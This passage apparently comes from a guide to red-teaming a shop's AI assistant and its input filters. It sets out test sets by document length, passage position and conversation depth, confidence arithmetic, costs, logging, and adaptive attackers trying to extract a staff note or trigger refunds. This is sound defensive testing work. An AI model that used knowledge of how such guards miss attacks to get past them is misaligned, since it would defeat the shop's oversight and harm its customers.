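| Length and position | 2,000, 8,000, 32,000, 100,000 and 200,000 tokens, with the harmful passage at the start, a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, or at the end | The set of harmful passages | 750, or 30 for each combination |
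| Conversation depth | 1, 5, 15 and 30 turns before the harmful request | 32,000 tokens in total | 120, or 30 for each depth |
| Harmless long documents | Warranties, supplier terms, manuals and email threads | 200,000 tokens each | 300 |

Keeping the total length constant in the depth test separates the effect of more turns from the effect of more text. The harmless documents should resemble what customers send and include some that are easy to mistake for attacks, such as a manual that explains how to override a device's settings. The shop also needs ordinary short messages, including angry complaints about refunds, to measure false alarms on the other 99% of requests.

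Thirty cases are enough to find a serious weakness but not to prove that a filter works well. If the guard misses none of 30 attacks, the shop can be 95% confident that the miss rate for that kind of attack is below about 10%, but no lower. To show that a rate is below 1%, the shop needs about 300 cases with no errors, which is why the plan includes 300 harmless long documents. At the false-alarm rate assumed earlier, the chunked guard would flag about 97 of them.

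The three tests in the table contain about 115 million tokens of input. Anthropic halves its prices for work that doesn't need an immediate answer, so running the tests through Sonnet 5.5 would cost about $115, about as much as one day of normal service. The shop can afford to repeat them whenever it changes the model, the guard or the system prompt.

For each case, the developer should record whether each filter flagged the text, whether the model broke the rule and whether a forbidden action took effect. The payment records show whether the shop made a refund, regardless of what the assistant told the customer. Recording each filter's result separately also shows which cases more than one filter missed.

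The final test should not include cases used to choose the threshold. Kramár and colleagues also tested on different kinds of prompts from those they used to choose thresholds. A shop that chose its threshold using short messages and tested it only on similar ones would not find out that its guard flags a third of long files.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that defences that look strong against a fixed set of attacks often fail when attackers adapt to them. The shop should therefore also give testers the system prompt, a description of the filters and a fixed number of attempts, and record how many attempts they need to break each rule. If testers typically need forty attempts to get a staff note, a limit of ten attempts per account would stop many attackers, but not one who can open more accounts.
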